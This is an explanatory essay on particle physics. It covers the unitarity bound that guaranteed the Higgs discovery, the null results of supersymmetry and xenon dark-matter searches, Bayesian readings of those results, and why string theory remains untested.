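If there is a Higgs boson, the W bosons can exchange that too. Its contribution also grows as E², but with the opposite sign. The growth cancels completely if the Higgs boson couples to the W with exactly the strength that the theory prescribes, and what is left at high energy is a constant. In their first short paper, Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*, found that this constant is proportional to G_F × M_H². For two W bosons alone, keeping it below 1 requires a Higgs mass of at most about 1.2 TeV. They then added pairs of Z bosons and pairs of Higgs bosons, which makes the strongest combination one and a half times as large:

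a_0 = 3 G_F M_H² / (8π√2)

where only the size matters. The condition that this be no greater than 1 gives their bound,

M_H ≤ (8π√2 / 3G_F)^(1/2)

The numerator is 35.5 and the denominator is 3.50 × 10^-5 per GeV squared. Their ratio is 1.02 × 10^6 GeV squared, and its square root is 1,008 GeV, or about 1 TeV.

The two figures come from different conventions. With the stricter limit of 1/2, the bound on the Higgs mass would be about 710 GeV, and with the looser limit of 1, the theory without a Higgs boson would hold up to about 1.7 TeV. Wulzer's rougher method gives 3 TeV for the same case. The theorem therefore gives a range of energies around 1 TeV, and none of these numbers is a precise prediction.

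If the Higgs boson had been heavier than the bound, the later corrections would have been as large as the first approximation, and the weak force would have become strong at TeV energies. Real probabilities would still not have exceeded one. If the force did become strong, Lee and colleagues expected the W and Z bosons to behave rather like protons and neutrons at energies of a few GeV, combining into new short-lived particles and appearing in large numbers. They tried a rough calculation of such a system but left the problem open.

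### What the theorem assumed and what it guaranteed

A guarantee is only as good as its premises. In this case the important ones were:

- The probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. Quantum mechanics has this built in, and every successful use of it since the 1920s counts in its favour.
- The W and Z bosons exist and have mass. In 1977 nobody had detected either. The evidence was indirect, mainly the discovery at CERN in 1973 of a new kind of weak interaction that the electroweak theory required. The direct evidence came in 1983.
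- The W, the Z and the photon act on each other with the strengths that the symmetry fixes. LEP, the electron-positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel before it, tested this in the 1990s.
- The first approximation is a good guide for as long as it stays small. This is a point about mathematics, and it is why the limit is approximate.

The LEP test measured a cancellation of the same kind as the one in the proof. An electron and a positron can turn into two W bosons by way of a neutrino, a photon or a Z, and each contribution alone grows with energy. Quigg compares the measurements of the four LEP experiments with calculations that leave out the Z, or both the Z and the photon. The rates calculated that way rise too steeply and disagree with the data, while the full calculation agrees well. So physicists had already seen the symmetry limit such growth before the LHC started.

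The proof did not require the assumption that no unknown particle affects the collisions below 1 TeV, because any such particle would itself be a discovery.

The proof guaranteed a Higgs boson or some substitute. Quigg lists several substitutes that theorists had proposed. A new force might bind undiscovered particles together, and these could take the place of the Higgs field, much as pairs of electrons turned out to explain superconductivity, which physicists had first described with a field. The W bosons might interact strongly among themselves, or extra dimensions of space might hide the symmetry without any Higgs boson. A physicist in 2007 could therefore have given the standard Higgs boson no better than even odds and still have been nearly certain that something would appear. The proof set no lower limit on the Higgs boson's mass, and it gave no reason to expect anything beyond whatever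 stopped the growth.

The theorem also did not guarantee that a particular machine would detect the new physics. Wulzer's statement that it "offered absolute guarantee of new physics discoveries at the LHC" is a little too strong. Lee and colleagues calculated that a Higgs boson close to the bound would decay so quickly that the spread in its measured mass would be about as large as the mass itself, so it would not appear as a narrow peak in the data. Strongly interacting W bosons without any Higgs boson could have been even harder to detect.

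### From the bound to the discovery

In the 1970s most particle physicists were less interested in the Higgs boson than in the W and Z, and they built colliders to find them. According to Ellis, the Higgs boson became a higher priority once experimenters had found the W and Z and nobody had come up with a plausible alternative to something like it. Experimenters searched for the Higgs first at LEP, then at Fermilab's Tevatron and finally at the LHC.

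The bound helped to set the LHC's energy. The 1 TeV in the theorem is the energy of the colliding W bosons, but a collider cannot accelerate W bosons, because they decay almost at once. It has to collide protons, whose quarks each carry only part of the proton's energy and occasionally emit a W that carries even less. CERN therefore designed the machine for proton collisions at 14 TeV. The LHC also needed many collisions, because Lee and colleagues had examined several ways of producing a heavy Higgs boson and found none likely to yield many of them. Quigg expected the LHC to reach a hundred times the Tevatron's collision rate.

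On 4 July 2012 the two large LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. The LHC was then running at 7 to 8 TeV, little more than half its design energy, but that was enough because the particle's mass was so far below the bound. Theorists had identified the two clearest signals in the 1970s. Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos had calculated the decay into two photons, and Lee and colleagues had called the decay through two Z bosons into four electrons or muons "rather unmistakable". The measured mass also fixed the missing number λ at about 0.13, whereas a mass at the 1 TeV bound would have made it more than 8.

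The search for the top quark, a few years earlier, shows better than the Higgs search how a no-lose theorem affects how physicists interpret null results. After finding the bottom quark, physicists calculated that a bottom quark and its antiquark would turn into two longitudinal W bosons with an amplitude that grows as the square of the energy, unless a heavier partner stopped the growth. They therefore knew that this partner, the top quark, or something else in its place had to appear below about 3 TeV. Most expected the top quark to be much lighter than it is, and several colliders failed to find it before the Tevatron did in 1995, at about 173 GeV. Wulzer writes that physicists never considered giving up.

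After each of those failures, physicists said that the particle must be heavier than they had thought. That reply can protect almost any theory, but here the theorem limited how often they could use it. If a thorough search up to 3 TeV had found neither a top quark nor anything else new, they would have had to give up one of the theorem's premises, each of which had strong independent support. The Higgs search had the same kind of end point, although strongly interacting W bosons would have made it harder to tell when the search was complete.

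### The end of the guarantees

Wulzer (2015), in *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs*, calls the Higgs discovery revolutionary because it left particle physics, for the first time in fifty years, with no guaranteed discovery within reach. He explains that each theorem guaranteeing a discovery starts from an amplitude that grows as a power of the energy, which happens only when a theory contains a non-renormalisable interaction. The simplest example is Fermi's interaction, in which four particles meet at a point. Each discovery replaced one such interaction with a new particle, and after the Higgs boson was added, the theory of the electroweak and strong forces contained no more of them.

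| What physicists had established | Something new had to appear by | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi's theory of the weak force | about 3 TeV | W boson, 80 GeV |
| W bosons and the bottom quark | about 3 TeV | Top quark, 173 GeV |
| Massive W and Z bosons | 1 to 3 TeV | Higgs boson, 125 GeV |
| The standard model with gravity added | about 10^19 GeV | Nothing yet |

Gravity is the one case where the theorem is sound but gives experimenters no target. The amplitude for scattering gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity, also grows as E², so the standard model must fail at or below the Planck scale. No foreseeable collider can reach that scale.

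Wulzer checked whether the standard model might break down at a lower energy in some other way. The strengths of its forces change slowly with energy, and one grows, but none becomes too large below the Planck scale. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space could decay into a different state, but the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe, so this is not a contradiction either. Dark matter and neutrino masses show that the standard model is incomplete, but the particles responsible may be too heavy, or interact too weakly, to detect soon. Wulzer considers naturalness the nearest thing to a new theorem. This is the argument that the Higgs mass would be implausibly small unless further particles existed near 1 TeV, and he grants that it guarantees nothing.

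His conclusion holds only as far as physicists have measured the Higgs boson's couplings. The growth in W collisions cancels completely if the boson couples to the W with exactly the standard strength, and Wulzer notes that the limited accuracy of the measurements shows only that it cancels at least in part. If the real coupling is κ times the standard one, the growing part of the amplitude is multiplied by 1 - κ². The limit on the energy then becomes

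E ≤ 1.2 TeV / √|1 - κ²|

If the coupling were 2% below the standard value, something new would have to appear below about 6 TeV. If it were only 0.5% below, that limit would rise to about 12 TeV.

Kanemura and Nagai extend this argument to the Higgs boson's interaction with itself. Heavy particles that get most of their mass from the Higgs field would alter that interaction noticeably, even if the coupling to the W looked normal. By combining unitarity with the requirement that empty space be stable, they derive an upper limit on the new particles' mass from the size of the change. They call the result the "new no-lose theorem". The name fits less well than it did for the old theorem, because the 1977 argument started from facts that experimenters went on to confirm, while this one starts from a deviation that nobody had found when they wrote. If the couplings all have their standard values,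 the new theorem sets no limit.

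## What did the searches for supersymmetry and dark matter show when they found nothing?

Many physicists expected the LHC to find much more than the Higgs boson. They hoped above all for the particles that supersymmetry predicts, one of which might also make up dark matter, the unseen substance that accounts for roughly 85% of the matter in the universe. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energies since 2010 and has found no sign of these particles, and underground detectors have found no confirmed trace of dark matter. No theorem had guaranteed a discovery in either search, so physicists have had to judge how much the null results should count against the ideas behind the searches.

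### Supersymmetry and its missing partners

Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as electrons and quarks, and bosons, such as the photon and the Higgs. Supersymmetry, which theorists developed in the early 1970s, predicts a boson partner for every fermion and a fermion partner for every boson. The electron's partner is the selectron, and the top quark has two partners called top squarks. The partner of the gluon, which carries the strong force, is the gluino, and the Higgs boson's partner is the higgsino.

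If supersymmetry were exact, each particle would have the same mass as its partner, and physicists would have found the electron's partner, the selectron, at 0.5 MeV decades ago. So if supersymmetry exists, something must break it and make the partners heavier. The symmetry alone does not determine how much heavier, and theorists got their estimate of about 1 TeV from the naturalness argument.

That argument starts from a term in the standard model's equations, usually written m², which has to equal about -(88 GeV)² to give a Higgs boson of 125 GeV. Whatever value the term starts with, quantum mechanics adds corrections to it, because the Higgs field interacts with particles that briefly appear in empty space. Physicists add up these corrections to an energy Λ, called the cut-off, where they assume that some other theory takes over. The largest comes from the top quark:

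δm² = -(3y² / 8π²) × Λ²

Here y is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, which is close to 1, so the factor in front of Λ² is about 0.038. With a cut-off of 1 TeV, the correction is -(195 GeV)², about five times the required value. The starting value must then cancel four-fifths of it, which is unremarkable. With a cut-off of 10 TeV, the correction is a hundred times larger, about 490 times the required value, so the starting value and the correction must cancel to about one part in 500. If the standard model held up to the Planck scale, they would have to match to more than thirty digits. Physicists call such a close cancellation fine tuning.

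Supersymmetry removes the problem because bosons and fermions contribute with opposite signs. The top squarks cancel the part that grows as Λ², and what remains depends on their own mass M. If both have the same mass, the remainder is roughly

δm² = -(3y² / 4π²) × M² × ln(Λ/M)

where Λ is now the energy at which the symmetry breaking reaches the squarks. With Λ at 100 TeV, the formula gives these values:

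| Mass of the top squarks | Correction, as a multiple of the required m² |
|---|---|
| 0.4 TeV | 9 |
| 1.3 TeV | 70 |
| 3 TeV | 300 |
| 10 TeV | 2,200 |

This simple formula leaves out the other partners and many details, but it shows why heavier partners mean finer tuning. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice decided to tolerate a cancellation of one part in ten and derived upper limits on the partners' masses. With that tolerance, the formula allows top squarks up to about 440 GeV. A tolerance of one part in a hundred allows them up to 1.6 TeV, and nothing in the theory favours either tolerance.

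### What physicists expected and what the LHC found

Quigg wrote in 2007 that particle physicists anticipated "a great harvest of discoveries" at the LHC, and called the 1 TeV region "fertile terrain for new physics". Brooijmans, Delgado and colleagues were more cautious in *New Physics at the LHC* (2008), where they saw "no clear-cut indications" of what the experiments might observe, apart from the argument about colliding W bosons. They listed possible signals so that experimenters would not miss any, many of them unrelated to supersymmetry.

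One model has an extra dimension of space, which gives every known particle a set of heavier copies. In simulations with masses matched to those of a supersymmetric model, the two models produced muons in similar patterns, and the difference became harder to see as the masses rose. A discovery at the LHC might therefore have left physicists unsure for some time whether they had found supersymmetry. The simulations also implied that the LHC could detect copies with masses around 500 GeV using less data than it went on to collect in its first two years. So physicists knew in advance that failing to find particles this light would be informative.

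ATLAS and CMS found no superpartners. If the lightest superpartner is light, stable and invisible to the detectors, the 13 TeV collisions recorded from 2015 to 2018 exclude gluinos up to about 2.3 TeV, partners of the light quarks up to about 1.8 TeV and top squarks up to about 1.3 TeV. The collision energy has since risen only to 13.6 TeV, so later data can move these limits only modestly. The limits are much weaker if the invisible particle is nearly as heavy as the particle that decays into it, because the decay then leaves little detectable energy. Naturalness bears most directly on the higgsino, but the searches exclude higgsinos only up to about 200 GeV at best.

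The Higgs boson's measured mass of 125 GeV gave supersymmetry some support. The simplest supersymmetric models required the mass to be below about 135 GeV, whereas the unitarity bound allowed anything up to about 1 TeV. But in those models the mass exceeds that of the Z boson, 91 GeV, only because of corrections from the top quark and its supersymmetric partners, the top squarks. A mass of 125 GeV requires top squarks that are either very heavy or mixed in a particular way, and heavy ones reintroduce the fine tuning that supersymmetry was meant to remove.

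### The premise that naturalness lacks

The naturalness argument resembles the unitarity argument for the Higgs boson, since both involve a quantity that grows with energy unless something new stops it. In the unitarity case, unlimited growth would lead to probabilities greater than one, which contradict quantum mechanics, whereas in the naturalness case it would only require two numbers to cancel to one part in 500, which is possible. A no-lose theorem based on naturalness would need the further premise that the constants of nature never cancel this closely by accident, and nobody has derived that premise.

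Close coincidences do happen. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so the Moon can just cover it during an eclipse, and astronomers do not look for a law to explain this. Nobody knows how probable each starting value of the Higgs mass was, so nobody can say how unlikely the coincidence in that mass is. Experiments measure only the sum of the starting value and the correction, and some standard methods of calculation produce no Λ² term at all. Defenders of naturalness reply that, whichever method one uses, the Higgs mass would still be sensitive to any much heavier particle that interacts with the Higgs field. They are right, but their argument then depends on heavy particles that nobody has detected.

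Naturalness has had successes, though. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee considered the tiny difference in mass between two kinds of kaon, a short-lived particle. Such a small difference would have required an unexplained cancellation unless a new quark, called charm, had a mass of no more than a few GeV. Experimenters discovered particles containing the charm quark that November, and its mass is about 1.3 GeV. So naturalness deserves some weight as a rule of thumb, and physicists were reasonable to build searches around it, though they had less reason to be confident that the searches would succeed.

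### Why dark matter seemed to point to the same energy

Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity. For example, light bends more as it passes large galaxies than their visible matter can explain. A leading candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, and the lightest supersymmetric partner could be one. The main argument for WIMPs comes from a calculation of how many would have survived from the early universe.

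When the universe was hot enough, ordinary particles collided and produced pairs of WIMPs as fast as other pairs annihilated. As it cooled, ordinary particles no longer had enough energy to make new ones, while annihilation continued to reduce the number of WIMPs. Space was also expanding, and by the time the temperature, in energy units, had fallen to about a twentieth of the WIMP's mass, WIMPs met so rarely that annihilation practically stopped. The density of the survivors today is roughly

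Ωh² ≈ (3 × 10^-27 cm³/s) / ⟨σv⟩

where ⟨σv⟩ is the average of the annihilation cross-section, a measure of how readily two WIMPs annihilate, multiplied by their relative speed. WIMPs that annihilate more readily leave fewer survivors. Astronomers have measured Ωh² for dark matter as 0.12, so ⟨σv⟩ has to be about 2.5 × 10^-26 cm³/s.

For a particle of mass m that interacts with strength α, ⟨σv⟩ is very roughly α²/m². With α at 0.03, about the strength of the weak force, the required value corresponds to a mass of around 650 GeV. Physicists had already expected new particles in this mass range because of naturalness, a separate argument, and they called the agreement the "WIMP miracle".

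The calculation fixes only the ratio of α to m. A particle a thousand times lighter that interacts a thousand times more weakly would leave the same density of dark matter. Kim Griest and Marc Kamionkowski showed in 1990 that a WIMP produced in this way has a maximum mass, because unitarity limits how readily particles of a given mass can annihilate. With the density measured since then, that maximum is around 100 TeV, far beyond the LHC's reach. The calculation also does not determine how often a WIMP would strike an atomic nucleus, which is what the underground detectors look for.

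### The xenon detectors

The LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) detector holds seven tonnes of active liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A particle that hits the xenon produces a flash of light and knocks electrons loose. An electric field pulls these electrons to the top of the tank, where they cause a second flash. The relative size of the two flashes shows whether the particle struck a nucleus or, as with most natural radioactivity, an electron. To guard against bias, the collaboration added artificial WIMP-like events to the data and removed them only later. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports no excess over the expected background in 280 days of data.

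Experimenters state such results as an upper limit on the cross-section for a WIMP to scatter off a single proton or neutron. The table gives each search's strongest limit, at 90% confidence, for the simplest kind of scattering, which does not depend on the nucleus's spin.

| Experiment | First reported | Upper limit on the cross-section | At a WIMP mass of |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUX (United States) | 2013 | 7.6 × 10^-46 cm² | 33 GeV |
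| XENONnT (Italy) | 2023 | 2.6 × 10^-47 cm² | 28 GeV |
| PandaX-4T (China) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^-47 cm² | 40 GeV |
| LZ (United States) | 2024 | 2.2 × 10^-48 cm² | 40 GeV |
| XENONnT (Italy) | 2025 | 1.7 × 10^-47 cm² | 30 GeV |

LZ's limit is about 10^22 times smaller than the area of a proton. Experiments long ago ruled out the simplest version of the idea, in which WIMPs scatter by exchanging Z bosons, because it implies a cross-section of around 10^-39 cm². Null results have also refuted positive claims. In 2013 other groups had data that looked like light WIMPs, but Akerib, Araújo and colleagues (2014) found in *A Detailed Look at the First Results* that the LUX data conflicted with that interpretation.

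The LZ limit is partly due to luck. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (2025), the published version, reports that a typical run of the same experiment would have given a limit of 5.1 × 10^-48 cm², more than twice as high. *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) gives LZ's goal as a sensitivity of 3 × 10^-48 cm² after 1,000 days of data, in about 2028. The current limit is already below that, so the remaining data may not lower it much.

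### The neutrino background

Neutrinos from the Sun and from cosmic rays striking the atmosphere pass through any amount of rock, and they can bounce off a whole xenon nucleus just as a WIMP would. The most important solar neutrinos here come from boron-8 decay, and they cause recoils almost identical to those from a WIMP of about 6 GeV. The LZ collaboration searched 5.7 tonne-years of data for WIMPs of 3 to 9 GeV and found none, but it did detect a signal of the expected strength from these neutrinos, at 4.5 standard deviations (Akerib 2025).

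For heavier WIMPs, the main neutrino background comes from the atmosphere and is much rarer, so detectors will reach it later. While there is almost no background, doubling the data makes the limit about twice as strong. Once neutrinos are common, the limit improves only with the square root of the amount of data, and it hardly improves at all when the uncertainty in the number of neutrinos exceeds any WIMP signal. Penning (2026), presenting the LZ results, described this background as "Not a hard floor, a slowly rising fog". Physicists could in principle tell WIMPs from solar neutrinos by measuring the direction of each recoil, because solar neutrinos arrive from the direction of the Sun, but today's large xenon detectors cannot do this. The groups behind LZ and XENONnT plan a joint successor, XLZD, which would take this kind of search nearly as far as is practical.

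### One unexplained event

In September 2026 LZ reported an event that it could not easily explain. The collaboration had extended its search to recoils of up to about 270 keV, well above the energies expected from the simplest WIMPs, and found one recoil of 248 keV where it expected almost no background. The significance is 2.6 standard deviations after allowing for the number of models tested. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) describes this as a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds could explain the event. More precisely, 0.5% is the chance that an experiment like this would see something so striking if there were only background. The probability that this event is background also depends on how likely dark matter of the right kind was to begin with. Rick Gaitskell, LZ's spokesperson, said, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

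Five weeks after the announcement, *LUX-ZEPLIN's Stairway to Heaven* (Bose, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) already cited about ninety papers interpreting the event. Theorists had responded similarly in December 2015, when ATLAS and CMS saw a small excess of photon pairs at 750 GeV. They wrote about 500 papers on the excess, which had disappeared by the following August as more data came in. With so many models available, a model's fit to a single event is very weak evidence for it.

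One early interpretation of the LZ event involved a higgsino of 1.1 TeV, the mass at which higgsinos would have survived the early universe in the right numbers to account for dark matter. It could produce a rare, energetic recoil if the collision turned it into a slightly heavier state. But the Sun should capture such particles, and they would annihilate there and produce neutrinos that the IceCube detector at the South Pole has not seen. Bose and colleagues report that earlier papers had used this to constrain the 1.1 TeV higgsino strongly, though it could still be viable under unusual assumptions about the speeds of dark matter particles. The Russian news report *Тяжёлое «хиггсино» может объяснить необычный сигнал тёмной материи — и не противоречить IceCube* (2026) describes a model that fits better with a mass from 2 TeV to hundreds of TeV. Heavier higgsinos annihilate less readily, so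 the standard calculation would leave too many of them, and the model needs another explanation of how dark matter formed.

### How proponents responded to the null results

Many supporters of supersymmetry concluded that the partners are heavier than they had hoped and accepted more fine tuning. Others looked for versions of the theory in which the standard searches would miss light partners, for instance because the partners decay without leaving an invisible particle behind.

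Nima Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos had proposed a more radical change in 2004, before the LHC ran. Their theory, split supersymmetry, gives up naturalness by making the squarks and selectrons too heavy to help keep the Higgs mass low. The gluino and the higgsino can stay fairly light, which preserves two other attractions of supersymmetry: a dark matter candidate and the meeting of the three forces' strengths at a very high energy. The theory also made a new prediction, that gluinos would live unusually long and some might travel a visible distance before decaying or even stop inside the detector. ATLAS and CMS have excluded such gluinos at masses up to roughly 2 TeV. By Lakatos's standard, split supersymmetry had new content, but observation has not yet corroborated it.

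Dark matter researchers turned to lighter and more feebly interacting particles, which the relic-density calculation had always permitted. They also turned to axions, very light particles that theorists had proposed in the late 1970s to solve an unrelated problem in the theory of the strong force, so research on axions can hardly count as a rescue of the WIMP.

### Retreat or ordinary updating?

In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) treats the missing superpartners as a serious failure for string theory, which uses supersymmetry. He grants that string theory is flexible enough to absorb any failed prediction, but argues that the failure should still lower confidence in the theory, because a discovery would have raised it. This follows from Bayes' formula. He adds that the LHC's results should lower confidence in string theory "dramatically", but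 that conclusion also requires a claim about how strongly the theory had implied that the LHC would find superpartners.

Some see nothing unusual in supersymmetry's proponents raising their predictions for superpartner masses after searches found nothing, since physicists had also kept raising their estimate of the top quark's mass. But a no-lose theorem set a fixed upper limit on the top quark's mass, whereas the limit that naturalness sets on superpartner masses rises whenever physicists accept more fine-tuning.

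A simple example shows what ordinary updating requires. Suppose that before the LHC started, a physicist gave supersymmetry a 50% chance of being true, and thought that if it was true there was an 80% chance that its particles were within the LHC's reach. Allow a 5% chance that the experiments would miss particles within reach. If supersymmetry is true, the chance of finding nothing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. If it is false, that chance is 1. Her new probability for supersymmetry is

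(0.5 × 0.24) / (0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.19

The probability that supersymmetry is true but its particles are out of reach has meanwhile risen from 10% to 16%. Most of the remaining probability for supersymmetry lies there, so she would be right to turn her attention to heavy partners. This shift is a legitimate update because her overall confidence in supersymmetry has dropped from 50% to 19%, though it would look like a retreat to an outsider. Someone who moves to heavier partners and stays just as confident as before has made a mistake.

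Confidence in supersymmetry would fall only from 50% to about 42% for a colleague who had given the particles a 30% chance of being within reach. The size of the drop therefore depends on what people expected beforehand, and nobody is entitled to switch to the 30% figure after seeing the result. Quigg's "great harvest" covered more than supersymmetry, but it suggests that many physicists were closer to 80% than to 30%. Barbieri and Giudice's tolerance of one part in ten also suggests this, since it put the top squarks well within the LHC's reach.

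For WIMPs the effect is more gradual. Suppose a physicist gave a 50% chance to dark matter being a WIMP of about 40 GeV, and thought its cross-section equally likely to fall in any power of ten between 10^-44 and 10^-50 cm². LZ's limit excludes about 61% of that range, which lowers her 50% to about 28%. A future detector that reached 10^-49 cm² and found nothing would lower it to about 14%. Below that, the neutrino background would make each further step much harder, so this method could do little more to test the remaining possibility.

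## Why has string theory gone untested for fifty years?

The searches for superpartners and WIMPs at least narrowed down what the theories that predict them allow. String theory has not had even that kind of test, although theorists have studied it as a theory of gravity since 1974. This is because strings are far too small for any instrument to detect, and the theory is too unfinished for anyone to work out what it implies for things physicists can already measure.

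### From the strong force to gravity

According to string theory, every particle is a tiny vibrating string, and the pattern of vibration determines which particle it appears to be. The idea began as a theory of the strong force. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote a formula for collisions between strongly interacting particles, and within about two years several physicists had realised that it describes strings roughly as long as a proton is wide, 10^-15 metres. But the equations implied a massless particle with two units of spin, and no strongly interacting particle has those properties. By 1973 physicists had a better theory of the strong force, in which quarks exchange gluons.

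In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz, and independently Tamiaki Yoneya, proposed that the unwanted particle was the graviton. Theorists already knew that a massless particle with two units of spin has to act on everything that carries energy, as gravity does. To make the force as weak as gravity, the strings had to shrink by a factor of about 10^20, to 10^-35 metres. The proposal also offered a way to stop the graviton amplitude from growing as the square of the energy, because strings are spread out and never meet at a single point.

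The supersymmetric version of the theory is consistent only if space has nine dimensions. Few physicists worked on it until 1984, when Schwarz and Michael Green showed that an inconsistency threatening the theory cancels out. According to Discover's *The String Theory Backlash*, theorists everywhere then rushed to learn the subject.

### Two separate delays

In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid names both obstacles and adds that decades of hard work have not come close to producing a complete theory.

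The energy at which strings would show themselves is usually put near the Planck scale. Compared with the LHC's collisions, that is

(1.2 × 10^19 GeV) / (1.36 × 10^4 GeV) ≈ 9 × 10^14

times as high. Some versions of the theory put the string scale at 10^17 GeV, which narrows the gap from almost fifteen powers of ten to about thirteen.

String theory is incomplete because physicists mostly calculate by assuming that strings rarely join or split and then adding small corrections. In 1995 Edward Witten argued that the five known versions are limiting cases of a single underlying theory, but nobody has written down its full equations.

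Solving either problem alone would make string theory much easier to test. Physicists could use a Planck-scale collider to look for a series of increasingly heavy particles, one for each more energetic vibration of the string, and they could recognise the series without a finished theory. They might also be able to test a finished theory without a new collider. If the theory yielded the mass of the electron or the strength of the electric force, they could check that value at once against existing measurements, much as Einstein's 1905 calculation of Brownian motion let physicists test atomic theory with microscopes that had existed for decades.

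### Hidden dimensions and the landscape

We see only three dimensions of space, so theorists assume that the other six are curled up too small to notice, an idea they call compactification. The shape of these six dimensions determines which particles and forces appear at low energies.

The sizes of the hidden dimensions can also vary from place to place, and each size would look to us like a new field. If nothing fixed the values of these fields, they would generally produce extra forces that nobody has observed. Since the early 2000s theorists have mostly dealt with this by adding fluxes, which resemble magnetic field lines threaded through the holes in the hidden shape. Flux comes in whole units, and its energy depends on the size of the hole, so it can make a dimension settle at a particular size.

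Each choice of fluxes gives a different possible universe, with its own particles and constants. A shape with 500 independent places for flux, each with ten allowed values, would give 10^500 combinations. Physicists most often quote this figure for the landscape, the set of universes that string theory seems to allow. A later estimate is 10^272,000. Andriot (2026), in *Dark energy from string theory*, calls such counts naive because physicists do not always check that the fluxes satisfy every condition or that all the sizes settle at fixed values. The solutions counted also have no dark energy, the unknown component that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, so none of them yet describes our universe.

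A large landscape weakens prediction because physicists do not know which of its universes we live in. If only one universe in 10^200 fit everything measured so far, a landscape of 10^500 would still contain 10^300 that did, and these may differ in what the next experiment would find. Whatever the result, some of them would probably survive. Searching for the right one is also hard. In 2007 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas argued that, in simplified models, finding a universe with a small enough cosmological constant belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

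Some low-energy theories should still be impossible to obtain from string theory because, as Andriot points out, the hidden dimensions cannot generate every combination of fields and energies. Theorists have derived semi-realistic models of particle physics from strings, though rarely together with a realistic cosmology. Some physicists count the landscape as a strength, since among so many universes a few should have a cosmological constant as small as ours.

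### Three ways strings might have shown up

Many string theorists hoped that the LHC would find superpartners, but string theory does not fix their masses, so it survived the null results.

Large extra dimensions would have been more dramatic. In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali suggested that gravity is weak only because it leaks into hidden dimensions that other forces cannot enter. If there are n such dimensions of size R, then, in units where a length is an inverse energy,

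M_P² ≈ M^(n+2) × R^n

where M_P is the Planck scale and M is the energy at which gravity really becomes strong. If M is 1 TeV, a single extra dimension would have to be larger than the orbit of Neptune, which is plainly wrong. Two would have to be a few millimetres across, and in 1998 nobody had tested gravity much below that distance. Table-top experiments have since confirmed Newton's inverse-square law down to 30 or 40 micrometres, and the LHC has found no sign of gravitons escaping into hidden dimensions. With more dimensions or a higher M the idea survives, and string theory never required M to be low.

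Some versions of the theory also allow cosmic strings, which the early expansion of the universe would have stretched to astronomical length. Such a string would act as a gravitational lens, producing two identical images of one galaxy. In 2003 a team reported a promising pair, but Hubble telescope images showed in 2006 that it was two similar galaxies. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe, rule out strings heavier than about 10^20 kilograms per metre. Lighter strings may still exist, but most versions of string theory do not require them.

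Claims of a test still appear, such as King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (2026), which announced in August that physicists had used a dark matter candidate to test extra dimensions. The headline overstates what such work can do, because a search like this could rule out particular shapes of the extra dimensions, but the landscape contains a great many others.

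### The swampland and the de Sitter conjecture

In 2005 Cumrun Vafa asked instead which universes string theory forbids. He gave the name "swampland" to theories that look consistent at low energies but cannot be part of any consistent quantum theory of gravity. The landscape had weakened string theory's ability to rule things out, and mapping the swampland would restore some of it. But the swampland's boundaries are mostly conjectures, which theorists have inferred from examples but not proved.

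One of them concerns dark energy. The simplest account of dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that never changes. In string theory this energy depends on fields such as the sizes of the hidden dimensions, and it stays constant only if those fields come to rest. A universe with constant positive energy and nothing else is called a de Sitter space. In 2018 Vafa and three colleagues conjectured that string theory does not allow this. In their proposal the energy density V always has a slope V′, and

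M × |V′| / V ≥ c

where M is the Planck scale divided by about five, and c is a number "of order one". A field at rest has V′ = 0, so it breaks the rule whenever V is positive. If the conjecture is right, dark energy must be changing.

Other theorists quickly objected that this was too strong. A revised version also permits a field balanced near the top of a sharply curved hill. Another version applies only at extreme values of the fields, where calculations are most reliable. Andriot regards that version as well tested against calculated examples, though not against observations.

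A reliable de Sitter solution would disprove the conjecture. Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed a way to construct one in 2003, and many other proposals have followed. Andriot concludes that nobody has yet produced a well-controlled one in four dimensions, because in most attempts some corrections are unknown, uncalculated or too large. Quanta Magazine reports that Bruno Bento and Miguel Montero found an explicit de Sitter solution in 2025, in which dark energy should weaken with time. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, objected in *This Week’s Hype* (2026) that the solution has five dimensions and looks nothing like the real world. That is true, but the solution still shows that string theory allows at least one kind of accelerating universe.

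### What DESI found

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light-years apart, allowing for later expansion. By measuring how large that distance looks at different epochs, astronomers can work out the expansion rate. They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly -1 for a cosmological constant. DESI's team let w change with redshift z, which measures how much the universe has expanded since the light set out:

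w = w0 + wa × z / (1 + z)

A cosmological constant means w0 = -1 and wa = 0. DESI's map is not enough to determine the two numbers, so the team combined it with data from the microwave background and catalogues of supernovae, exploding stars that serve as distance markers. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) collects the results. The table shows by how many standard deviations the data disagree with a constant.

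| Data combined with DESI's map | 2024 release | 2025 release | After supernova recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| The same, plus PantheonPlus supernovae | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
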